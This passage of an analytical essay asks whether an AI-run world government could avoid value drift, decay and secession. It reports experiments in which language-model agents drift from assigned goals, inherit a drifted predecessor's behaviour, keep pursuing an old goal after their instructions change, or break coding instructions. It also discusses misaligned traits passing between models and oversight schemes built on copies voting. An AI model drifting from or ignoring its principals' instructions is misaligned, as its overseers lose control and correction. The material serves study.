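The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof that, if the two start from the same parameters, a small enough step of training on the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the output is about. A successor with a new design would not start from its predecessor's parameters, so the proof would not apply to it.

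The trait also weakened as it passed from teacher to student, and the misaligned teacher's students gave mostly normal answers. If each generation passed on half of a trait's strength and nothing reinforced it, about a thousandth would remain after ten generations. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that a trait can pass unnoticed to the next model than that it would survive a long line of successors.

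## Value drift in a ruler that stays in power

A singleton could avoid successions by keeping one AI system in charge indefinitely, but that system could still undergo value drift. Value drift is a change in the goals of an agent or institution that its original goals would not endorse.

Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because it only makes sure that each machine runs its program correctly. If a thousand identical machines read the same reports of riots and all conclude that public meetings should be illegal, there is no malfunction to correct.

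### Learning that changes motives

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, human values change because of hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Engineers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals might be able to leave out most of these causes, but they couldn't leave out learning, so the system's motives might still change as it governed.

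Suppose a ruling system has the job of keeping the peace, and it finds that riots are rarer when newspapers are censored. At first it censors them only when it expects a riot. After decades, it censors them everywhere, even where riots are unlikely. Censorship began as a means to peace and has become a goal in its own right. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this kind of change "intrinsification".

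### Concepts that stop fitting the world

A goal refers to things in the world, and a ruler may discover that those things are not what it thought they were. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is its model of what exists. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to use its goal to decide which states to prefer.

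He works through a smaller case in full. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for the translation between the two models that let each of them best predict the other's movements and observations. The table shows the result, rounded, with a column for a second goal that he didn't consider:

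| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the original goal, since the agent still goes to the right end. But the goal of standing in place 3 becomes ambiguous. In the old corridor, place 3 was both the third from the left and the one next to the right end. In the new corridor these are different places, and the translation sends the agent to the one next to the right end. Whoever set the goal might have meant the third from the left, or might never have thought about the difference.

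De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also considers defining a goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, because its senses stay the same when its model changes. But a ruler whose goal was a high score on a survey of public happiness could achieve it by falsifying the survey.

### Selection inside the singleton

A ruler with no rivals may still employ billions of AI systems that compete for budgets, computers and promotion. Even perfect copies would differ somewhat once they had different jobs and experiences. If offices that win bigger budgets can run more copies of their staff, the traits that help win budgets will spread, including traits that nobody chose.

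Assadi describes how competition could change digital minds. They might become more focused, enjoy work more or fear underperforming more, and they might lose traits that had no competitive use, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case taken from Bostrom, they would lose consciousness because it didn't help them compete. Assadi adds that if someone later stopped the competition and chose a direction for the future, the competition would already have altered the values behind that choice.

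Small differences in growth are enough to change what a singleton's resources are used for. For example, 99 per cent of the resources might belong to offices that spend part of their income on what the founders valued and grow by 2 per cent a year. The other 1 per cent might belong to offices that spend everything on expansion and grow by 3 per cent. The expanding offices would own half of the resources after about 470 years and 99 per cent after about 940.

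The ruler could stop this by taking just under 1 per cent of the expanding offices' resources each year and spending it on something other than growth. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that only a singleton could keep up this kind of tax. But a singleton that doesn't use this power, and lets its own offices compete freely, can drift as far as a divided world would.

A ruler can control selection and still let firms compete for customers, as long as it checks that the firms that win are the ones it wants to encourage. Supervising the office that does the checking is harder. If that office's budget grows with the number of violations it reports, selection will favour staff who find too many violations.

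### Is it drift or learning?

*AGI and Lock-in* uses "preserve democracy" as an example of an instruction to an AI. Suppose that the founders of a world republic give this instruction to its AI administrators. The republic has ten million citizens with one vote each. Some are digital minds, which can copy themselves, and one rich digital citizen pays for eleven million copies of herself.

If a citizen can copy herself and every copy may vote, she wins every election, and power belongs to whoever can buy the most computers. If she and her copies share a single vote, a copy that has lived separately for forty years and has its own friends and opinions has almost no political rights. If the administrators ban copying, elections continue as the founders knew them, but only because the state forbids something the founders never considered. All three policies have some claim to preserve democracy.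 The founders assumed that one person meant one body and one mind, so copying creates an ontological crisis about the word "person".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs that a system's values have drifted:

- Its conclusion contradicts values that the original version stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice.
- A less informed version, after hearing a short and accurate summary of the conclusion, is confident that the system has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
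- The conclusion depends on something that the system itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

An administrator that abolished elections would show the first sign. The third sign might appear in the dispute over copies, if systems told first about bought elections excluded the copies and those told first about the forty-year-old copy included them.

The test that relies on a less informed version is the most troublesome, because ignorance can look like loyalty to the original values. A restored eighteenth-century republican who is told in one sentence that women now vote might call this a betrayal of the republic, yet accept it after a year of argument. An institution that let him veto changes on his first reaction would never extend the vote to women. If it accepted his later opinion instead, it would need a way to tell a year of argument from a year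 of manipulation.

Whether a change in a ruler's values counts as drift depends partly on how much reflection the original goals allow for. If the founders had told their administrators to follow whatever the founders would conclude after a century of discussion, even a radical change could be faithful to their wishes. The same change would be drift if the instruction had been to keep the voting laws of the founding year.

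### Asking earlier versions

To resist drift, an institution could restore its original judge, a stored mind that knows what the founders intended, for each difficult case. The judge would need to learn only what was relevant to the case, but a summary of a complicated case can bias the judge's decision. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes restoring many copies of the judge, giving them the facts and arguments in different orders, and letting them discuss the case. Some copies could also advise on how to inform the others.

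The three authors tentatively favour a central source of interpretation, so that different departments don't gradually develop their own versions of the founders' values. Supervising systems would check that the others understood the central interpretation and intended to follow it. But a central source could be a single point of failure, so the institution might keep several sources and settle any disagreements between them before anyone acted on their interpretations.

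The copies could decide by majority vote, but Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that voting would eliminate drift that is "effectively random". Suppose that some feature of a new dilemma misleads every copy at once with probability c. Otherwise the copies make independent mistakes, and m is the probability that most of them are wrong. The majority then fails with probability

c + (1 − c)m.

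More copies bring m closer to zero but do nothing about c. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of an independent mistake, the failure rates are:

| Number of copies | Failure rate if c = 0 | Failure rate if c = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 101 | Practically zero | 1.00% |

If the institution faced a thousand such dilemmas, it would need c to be below about 0.07 per cent to have an even chance of never making a shared mistake.

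Giving the copies different information reduces c if the presentation of the case caused the error. It doesn't help if all the copies tend to accept the same bad argument. Judges of different designs might not all accept it, but they might also start with slightly different values.

Another option, suggested in *AGI and Lock-in*, is to let a few testers who suspect drift raise the alarm, which would stop the process and reset everyone involved. This would catch errors that mislead most copies, but not errors that mislead all of them. It would also produce false alarms. If each of a hundred testers independently raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases, at least one would do so in 63 per cent.

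### Experiments on goal drift in AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents keep to a goal during a long task. Arike and colleagues put four language models in charge of a fictional investment fund, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Each agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while news stories and emails pushed it toward a competing goal, such as profit, without telling it to change its goal. The researchers compared its choices with those in a run without this pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They repeated each test with 20 random variations.

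When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Telling the agents to pursue their goal and ignore the other almost eliminated the drift.

A harder test measured something close to intrinsification, in which a means becomes an end in itself. The agents had to pursue profit temporarily as a means of reducing emissions, then return to that original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, and only slight drift in what it failed to sell.

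To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with filler text of the same length. The agents drifted much less in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. When the researchers replaced the agents' past replies with random strings, the agents drifted more as these replies accumulated. This suggests that agents imitate what they appear to have done before, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. A ruler with the same tendency could make an emergency measure permanent just because it had used the measure for a long time.

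Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found practically no drift over 30 quarters in any of the newer ones. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been stable on their own, generally continued the drift and made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

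This is a reason to be cautious about relying on restored judges. The new model had no history of its own and could still read the original instructions, yet the record of someone else's conduct often misled it. A restored judge would also have to read a record of the case. If that record contained fifty years of decisions that had gradually drifted, the judge might treat them as precedents. Several copies that read the same record could make the same mistake, and voting among them couldn't remove it.

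The effect depends on the setting. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients first in an emergency room, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. After taking over from a drifted agent, most models recovered much better than they had in the trading simulation. "Drift" is an awkward word here, since many people would think an agent that abandoned this goal had improved.

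Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. When the researchers changed the instructions after 15 quarters, both models consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A ruler like this might resist drift, but it might also ignore a lawful amendment to its constitution.

Drift can also tend in one direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested programming agents on conflicts such as convenience against security. The agents increasingly broke their instructions when pressure appealed to a safety-related value. GPT-5 mini drifted furthest toward such values, although it had been among the most stable models in the trading simulation. Stability in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to stability in another. If every copy drifts in the same direction, a majority vote among the copies will not correct the drift.

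Something similar can happen to a whole population. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people different cultural values and had them talk to one another. By a strict measure, the values of only 1.9 per cent of the characters run by GPT-4o drifted between their first two conversations and the complete record, compared with 6.4 per cent of those run by Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the overall distribution of values ended up systematically different from the one the researchers had assigned. Some of that difference may have been present from the first conversations, and the measure of individual drift would not detect it.

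All these experiments are very short compared with the life of a lasting singleton. In the trading simulations, the goal came from written instructions that the agent could still read, and the agent's parameters never changed. These simulations test whether an agent keeps following an order, and give little evidence about whether years of learning would alter its deeper values. The experiments also could not demonstrate the very low failure rates that permanent rule would require, since even 240 runs without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 1 per cent per run. They are more useful for finding weaknesses in particular safeguards, such as the restored judge's dependence on the record it reads.

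### The price of refusing to learn

An institution could also avoid anything that might change its values. If some argument regularly turned its judges against the founders' principles, the institution could build simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it from everyone else. When it couldn't resolve a dilemma without considering the argument, it would choose an imperfect but safe option. In the extreme case, it would stop all philosophical inquiry. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that even an incoherent set of values could remain stable in this way.

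Preventing value drift also makes the founders' mistakes permanent. Suppose they believed AI systems could not suffer, and staffed the government with billions of systems that it constantly tests and resets. Research on consciousness might show that this causes enormous suffering. It might also make officials doubt the government, so a government that feared drift would have a reason to forbid the research.

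A ban on philosophy might not stop values from changing. According to a summary of Hanson's views in *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, arguments are not the strongest pressure on values, so values can change in ways that no argument supports. For example, people who move from farms to cities may come to care about different things without anyone persuading them. If Hanson is right, an institution would have to control technology and social life as well as debate to prevent such changes.

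Hanson also thinks drift would remain a problem even if AI systems were aligned as well as humans are, because AI would make society change faster. If change became a hundred times faster, five centuries of change would take five years. He worries that the natural solution would be a "quiet civilization" that might not settle other stars within the next billion years.

Halting technology would spare the institution most new dilemmas, but mines would still run out and the climate would still change. The institution would have to deal with these problems using only the knowledge it had when it halted technology, and keep everyone else from learning more.

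### Could reflection lead everyone to the same values?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that institutions with different founding values could remain different. Finnveden and his co-authors allow that this might be false for institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously. If moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, careful inquirers might all discover the same ones. Institutions with different goals might also behave in much the same way because of Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, the idea that agents that reason alike in distant parts of the universe have grounds to compromise with one another's values.

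Assadi also distinguishes realist from subjectivist convergence. On a subjectivist view, there are no independent moral facts, but people might still come to agree if their deeper preferences were similar enough. Some apparent disagreements about values may be disagreements about facts, which better evidence could settle.

If reflection led everyone to the same values, a singleton could form without conquest or a treaty, because Bostrom allows a singleton to consist of shared values. Convergence could also make a singleton more stable, because reflective officials would have less to disagree about. But the founders' values would survive only if they happened to match those everyone converged on, so a ruler determined to keep different values would have to prevent reflection.

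Nobody has shown that such convergence would happen, and an institution would find it hard to recognise. Suppose it gave a thousand copies of its judge different starting values, let them reflect for a century, and found that they all reached the same conclusion. They might have discovered a moral truth, or a flaw in their shared design might have led them all to the same error. Agreement among minds of very different designs would be better evidence, though they could still have learned the same mistake from the same records.

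## Decay in the absence of rivals

A world government could survive coups and changes of leadership, keep its founders' values, and still govern gradually worse. Immanuel Kant expected something like this. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred separate states, despite the constant danger of war, to a single power that outgrew the others and became a universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory expands, and that a "soulless despotism" stifles the good in its subjects and then collapses into anarchy.

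Kant's argument is about size. In his day an order could take months to reach a distant colony, and telecommunications have removed much of that problem on Earth. But they haven't made it easier to apply one law to very different peoples, which Alesina and Spolaore treat as the main disadvantage of a large country. Hanson's worry about rot is about age and the lack of competitors, so it would apply even to a world government that could communicate instantly with every province.

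### Why a large system might rot

Hanson observes that some systems improve over time while others decay. The Earth's biosphere slowly accumulates innovations, although every organism in it dies. An industry with many firms keeps innovating, although individual firms slow down. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he asks which kind of system global governance resembles, and he leaves the question open. But his examples suggest an argument for expecting decay:

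1. Where many units compete, the failing ones disappear and better ones replace them, so the whole can improve while each part decays.
2. As a large unit adapts to new demands, its parts come to depend on one another in ways nobody planned.
3. These dependencies make each further change more expensive, so the unit changes less and fits its surroundings worse.
4. A world government is a single unit, and nothing outside it can take its place when it becomes too rigid to repair.

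Hanson adds that when outside threats weaken, politicians are freer to fight one another and to seek income through political favours. He also thinks some of the damage could occur without a world government. Officials in different countries already follow similar policies on medicine, finance, aviation and nuclear power, partly because they are reluctant to depart far from the international consensus. If every country adopts the same bad policy, no country is left to show that a different policy would work better.

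### Software, law and firms

Software is Hanson's clearest example of growing dependencies. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that could come to depend on each other, and a system with 100 parts has 4,950. Programmers can reorganise the code to make it flexible again for a while, but the owners of large systems almost always eventually discard them and start again. This is good evidence that old systems become hard to change, but much weaker evidence that they collapse, because old software usually keeps working, at increasing expense, until its owner switches to something better.

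Laws also become more complex and interdependent. The emperor Justinian ordered a simplification of Roman law in the sixth century, and Napoleon later adapted the result. This is encouraging for a singleton because the reform came from inside the state, and the eastern Roman Empire lasted another nine centuries. But that empire always had foreign enemies, so its history can't show whether a government without rivals would carry out such a reform.

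The evidence on firms is more precise. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. Thousands of companies were still alive in 2009, and leaving them out would have made the typical life look too short, so the researchers used survival analysis, which counts these companies as having lived at least that long. They estimated a half-life of 10 to 12 years and found that the risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age.

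Hanson cites this result himself. He bases his claim that firms rot on other research, which found that older firms grow more slowly.

Most of the companies didn't collapse. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of the deaths, but a singleton would have nobody to buy it. Bankruptcy and liquidation accounted for only 8 per cent. If they had been the only dangers, and had occurred at the same rate, a half-life of 10 years would have become about 125. The true figure could be lower, because the database lists the cause of another 28 per cent of deaths only as "other".

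Very old companies are hard to reconcile with a constant risk. At 10 per cent a year, about 4,500 of every 100 million companies would reach the age of 100, and probably none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, did not go into liquidation until 2006. Some organisations must be far safer than average, and a singleton might be one of them.

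### How long empires last

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) reports that Samuel Arbesman's 2011 study of 42 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 found lifespans consistent with a constant risk of ending, so a 20-year-old empire was as likely to end as a 200-year-old one. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about alien civilisations, reports that the lifetimes of past human civilisations also fit a constant risk, with an average of 336 years. The paper notes that its sample is neither representative nor unbiased. With that average, about 5 per cent of civilisations would last a thousand years.

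In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied survival analysis to 324 states from before 1800. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. According to Resilience, a second database of 291 polities gave similar results. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes. All four could operate in a world with only one state.

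These figures don't measure how long political unity lasts. Kemp, a co-author of Scheffer's who compiled the main dataset, explains that an end date can mark events as different as a complete collapse, Rome's change from republic to empire, or the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another after a coup. A singleton could go through the last two without splitting. Kemp also left out 30 polities whose dates or status as states were too uncertain, including the Venetian Empire and the Papal States, both of which were unusually long-lived. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) explains that the researchers excluded recent states partly because modern states behave so differently, which is also a reason to be cautious about applying the results to a future world government.

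### Constant risk or ageing?

If a state's risk of collapse stays constant as it ages, an old state is no more fragile than a new one. It ends through bad luck, and replacing its institutions would not make it safer. If the risk rises with age, something in the state is deteriorating, and thorough reform might restore it.

These figures are only illustrative. One state has a constant risk of 0.3 per cent a year. Another state's risk starts at 0.1 per cent, rises steadily to 0.5 per cent over two centuries and stays there. A third state's risk rises at the same rate, but the state rebuilds its institutions every 50 years, which returns the risk to 0.1 per cent.

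| State | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 55% | 5% |
| Ageing | 55% | 1% |
| Ageing, rebuilt every 50 years | 74% | 22% |

After two centuries, the constant and ageing states have the same record. Over a thousand years, rebuilding makes the ageing state more than twenty times as likely to survive. But reform is itself dangerous, as it was for the Soviet Union under Gorbachev. If each of the 19 rebuildings had a 5 per cent chance of destroying the state, its chance of lasting a thousand years would fall from 22 per cent to about 8 per cent. Rebuilding would still improve the state's chance of lasting that long unless each attempt had about a 15 per cent or greater chance of destroying it.

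Arbesman's result and Scheffer's may conflict less than they seem to. With only 42 empires, Arbesman could have missed a moderate rise in risk. Differences between states can also hide ageing. Suppose half of all new states have a constant 1 per cent annual risk of ending and the other half a constant 0.1 per cent. The average risk among the survivors falls from 0.55 per cent to about 0.23 per cent after two centuries, because most of the fragile states have gone. If every state were also slowly weakening, the two effects could cancel out and the average would look constant. The levelling off after two centuries might therefore mean that states stop ageing, or only that the fragile ones have already fallen. The loss of fragile states lowers the average risk without making any particular state safer, so it would not protect a singleton.

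Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose a mechanism for decline. They think the burden of administering and coordinating an empire grows exponentially until it outweighs the gains from expansion. If x is the empire's territory and t is the number of years since its peak (negative before the peak), then

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt)).

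Here r sets the initial pace of expansion and α is the rate at which the burden grows. The empire expands while the bracket is positive, before the peak, and shrinks once it turns negative. Roman and colleagues fitted this equation to fourteen empires. For Britain, the fitted burden grows by about 7 per cent a year. Over roughly the same period as Britain's decline, its Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. Roman and colleagues estimate that growth at 5 to 7 per cent a year.

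The close fit doesn't show that administration caused the decline. All fourteen empires rose and fell, so many curves with a single peak would fit them. Nazi Germany and Napoleonic France fit too, although foreign armies defeated both. Roman and colleagues also left out some abrupt losses that they blamed on the way sources record territory, including Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its empire between 1820 and 1822. But that loss was real, because Brazil declared independence in 1822. The burden in the equation also depends only on time, so an empire that loses half its provinces has as much to administer as before.

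### Weakness that nobody exploits

One commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that past civilisations rose and fell because they competed with one another, so their history may not apply to a monopoly. Someone replied that many civilisations decayed from within, and that invaders usually succeeded only after other factors had weakened their victims. The archaeologist Tim Kohler similarly says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that outside shocks are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

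This reply supports the case for collapse less than it appears to. If states fall because decay weakens them and invaders then destroy them, a decayed state with no invaders may survive. Caplan feared this outcome, and in a 2005 Econlib post he called movement toward world government the great political danger.

A government's survival depends on how strong it is compared with its opponents. Suppose that its power falls by 1 per cent a year while theirs stays the same. A foreign rival that began 80 per cent as strong would overtake it after 22 years. Domestic rebels who began 5 per cent as strong would need almost 300 years. The rebels would also depend on the same failing schools, factories and roads, so their power might decline as fast as the government's, in which case they would never catch up.

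Natural dangers such as drought do not become milder when a government becomes less competent. A stagnant singleton might survive for thousands of years and then fail to stop a pandemic or an asteroid that a more capable civilisation could have handled.

### Competition under a single manager

A singleton could try to keep the benefits of competition by letting firms, cities and provinces compete under its supervision. Governments already do this on a smaller scale. One commenter on *Will World Government Rot?* suggests that a world government should deal with planetary threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to smaller units. If one unit failed, others could take over its work, so the whole system wouldn't have to fail at once. Another commenter, in the discussion of past civilisations, compares small collapses to small forest fires, which burn dead wood that would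 otherwise build up until a single fire could destroy the whole forest.

Such competition works only if the central government allows provinces to fail and to adopt policies it dislikes. Hanson doubts that strong governments will. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that weak government may be a large part of why past societies competed so much and so kept adapting. A more capable government could hold a society together with less competition, but the culture might then become steadily less able to sustain that society.

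Even vigorous competition among provinces can't easily reveal a fault in the government that supervises them. Suppose a worldwide regulation reduces economic growth by half a percentage point a year. If half the provinces are exempt, they will be about 28 per cent richer than the others after 50 years, and the difference will be obvious. If no province is exempt, they will all grow more slowly, and the loss will be hard to notice. Competition will still show which province copes best with the regulation, but it won't show that they would all be better off without it.

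The central government could deal with this by exempting a few provinces from each of its rules in turn, or by paying independent inspectors to find its mistakes. But some exemptions would risk its supremacy, such as letting three provinces raise armies to test whether a ban on private armies is necessary. It also couldn't easily compare itself with an alternative central government, because a complete second government that was ready to take over would be a rival. And the rulers would still decide which findings to act on, including any finding that they themselves were the problem.

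Managed competition is therefore better at finding faults in policies and provincial offices than in the central authority's own powers. It also needs a measure of success, which the manager chooses.

### Competent rulers with bad goals

Hanson has proposed a system called futarchy, in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. It could give a government good advice about its policies, because people who spotted a mistake could profit by betting against it. But the markets would not correct a bad goal and would only make the government better at pursuing it.

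In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he had thought a world government using existing methods would be too incompetent to last long, but a world futarchy might be much more durable. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents content, it might prevent all rivals from arising as humanity comfortably dwindled toward extinction. Hanson says he had overlooked this danger.

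He has also worried that a world government might choose collective suicide. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, the argument starts with a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To have an even chance of living 83 years, or about a thousand months, that person needs a monthly risk of no more than about 0.07 per cent. For the same chance of lasting a million years, a government whose outlook changed every decade would need a risk below about 7 in a million at each of its 100,000 changes.

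Readers objected that governments don't behave like this. Public opinion usually shifts gradually, and elections spread over several years prevent a brief mood from deciding who controls the state. Most historical mass suicides followed a lost battle, and a world government would have no foreign enemy to lose to. One reader nevertheless applied an annual human suicide rate of 13.42 per 100,000 to a world government and calculated that it would have a 26 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. Nobody knows whether that rate is even roughly right for governments.

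Whether a world government makes extinction more likely depends on how far one government's weapons can reach. Suppose each government has an independent 1 per cent chance per century of trying to kill everyone it can. If there are ten governments and each can kill only its own people, the chance that all ten do so in the same century is 1 in 10^20, so a single world government, with its 1 per cent chance, is far more dangerous. If any of the ten can kill everyone on Earth, the chance of extinction is almost 10 per cent per century, and a world government reduces it to 1 per cent. Several readers made the second argument, citing nuclear weapons.

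### When decay would end the unity of the order

Slow growth, rigid laws and expensive administration would make a singleton's people poorer, but would not by themselves create a second power. The same is true of a decline in science or population, as long as the government remains stronger than anyone inside it.

Decay threatens unity when it weakens the government's means of enforcement. A government that can't pay or supply its troops gives their commanders a reason to support themselves by taxing the districts they occupy. If several commanders keep their districts, the order splits. A government that relied on AI systems would not have to worry about unpaid soldiers, but it would need working power stations and chip factories. It could therefore survive centuries without a new invention more easily than a few decades without the ability to repair what it had.

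A singleton could also end without anyone defeating it, by losing control of taxation and territory. The Zhou kings of ancient China kept their title for about five centuries after 770 BC while the lords who were supposed to serve them raised armies and fought one another. A world government could likewise keep its capital, flag and laws after its provinces had stopped obeying it, which is close to the anarchy Kant predicted.

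## Secession and the limits of distance

The Zhou lords ignored their king without formally leaving his kingdom. In a secession, a territory openly withdraws from a state and sets up its own government. A singleton could survive a secession if its central government could retake the territory whenever it chose, because that government would still be supreme and the territory would be independent only by permission. But a territory it couldn't retake would be a second top-level power.

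### When leaving pays

Let G be what a territory would gain from governing itself, minus what it would lose in trade and protection. Let q be the probability that the central government would defeat it, and w the cost to the territory of fighting. If the territory expects a war, seceding pays when

(1 − q)G > w.

G is high where people want very different things from their government. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, distance includes such differences. The government may also decide not to fight, as Sweden did when Norway left in 1905.

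Britain was much stronger than its thirteen American colonies in 1775, but it had to fight them across an ocean. News of the first battle, at Lexington, took almost six weeks to reach London, so ministers gave orders about a situation that had already changed. France further reduced Britain's chances by supplying the colonists with gunpowder, recognising the United States in 1778 and sending the fleet that trapped a British army at Yorktown in 1781.

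Biafra also had strong reasons to leave. Mobs and soldiers had killed thousands of Igbo people in northern Nigeria in 1966, and the region that seceded in 1967 contained much of the country's oil. But only five states recognised it, and Britain and the Soviet Union armed the Nigerian government. Biafra surrendered in January 1970, after a blockade and a famine that may have killed more than a million people.

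Under a world government, rebels would have no foreign backers, and an embargo would cut them off from everyone, whereas Biafra could at least fly in food and weapons. But rebels would also have no foreign enemies to fear.

Suppose a province values self-government at 30 and protection against foreign enemies at 10, and would lose 5 by fighting. In a divided world, independence means giving up that protection, so G, the net value of independence, is 20. If a foreign ally gives the province a 40 per cent chance of winning, its expected gain is 8, which is more than the 5 it would lose, so it rebels. Under a world government there are no foreign enemies, so G rises to 30. If the province has a 10 per cent chance of winning alone, its expected gain is only 3 and it stays. If it has a 20 per cent chance, its expected gain is 6 and it rebels. The loss of foreign allies therefore has to reduce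 the rebels' chances a great deal to offset the loss of a common enemy.

The government also has to consider its other provinces. If a province is worth 10 to the government, and it would lose 30 by fighting to retake the province, it should let the province go. But if letting it go would encourage three more provinces of the same value to leave, the government would lose 40 in total, which is more than it would lose by fighting.

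A settlement in space could secede only if it could survive alone. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) defines colonising space as creating self-sustaining colonies. A base that relied on spare parts from Earth would not meet this definition, and its independence would last only until its stores ran out.

### What a signal delay rules out

No signal can travel faster than light. The table shows what this would mean for a government on Earth. It assumes that a fleet sent to another star travels at a tenth of the speed of light and leaves as soon as news of a revolt arrives.

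| | Mars | Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | Far side of the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way signal | 3 to 22 minutes | 4.2 years | About 100,000 years |
| Command: a report and an order in reply | 6 to 45 minutes | 8.5 years | 200,000 years |
| Supervision: age of the latest news | Up to 22 minutes | 4.2 years | 100,000 years |
| Punishment: a fleet arrives after a revolt | Months to about 3 years, with present rockets | 47 years | 1.1 million years |
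| Dispute settlement: claim, question, answer and ruling | Up to 90 minutes | 17 years | 400,000 years |

Earth could govern Mars in most respects. The signal delay would prevent Earth from directing a battle or guiding a crew through a fire, but courts, inspections and budgets could work much as they do now.

At Proxima Centauri, the government could not command anyone in an emergency. It could set general policy, but would have to guess the conditions in which settlers would carry it out. Its inspectors would learn of a secret weapons programme at least four years late. It could still punish the settlers, but the threat might not deter anyone. A settlement that values each year 5 per cent less than the one before would give a punishment 47 years away only a tenth of its full weight. Only rulers who expected to live a very long time or cared about their successors would take the threat seriously.

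The delay across the galaxy rules out all four functions. A single lawsuit would take longer than the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

Fast minds would make these delays worse. To an AI system that thought a thousand times faster than a person, waiting 22 minutes for a signal from Mars would be like waiting 15 days. A society that had stopped changing could tolerate much longer delays, because old instructions would still fit its circumstances.

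A government could avoid most of this problem by sending officials who would make the same decisions it would. The officials would then need to stay loyal and arrive before anyone else.

### Selection among settlers

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models what happens if nobody controls who settles the stars. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" toward new oases. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first to land gets it.

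If a colony has gathered resources R, each seed costs C, and it takes A launches for one seed to survive the journey, the number of successful new colonies is

G = R/(C × A).

Suppose that a colony has 1,000 units of resources, each seed takes 10 units to make, and one seed in 50 survives. The colony launches 100 seeds and founds two new colonies. It could have launched earlier, with only 500 units, and still have founded one. Colonists who do this get ahead of those who wait. At the leading edge, selection continues until nobody can go faster and still replace themselves, so G, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to found another colony, falls to one. (This G is unrelated to the gain from secession.)

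Colonists at the front therefore come to value whatever keeps them there. If their descendants inherit these preferences, any who fall behind will hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

His assumptions describe a world in which no singleton controls settlement. He also leaves out the resources needed to defend an oasis, and says future work should consider property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton would have to act early, because it couldn't easily overtake settlers already travelling near the speed of light.

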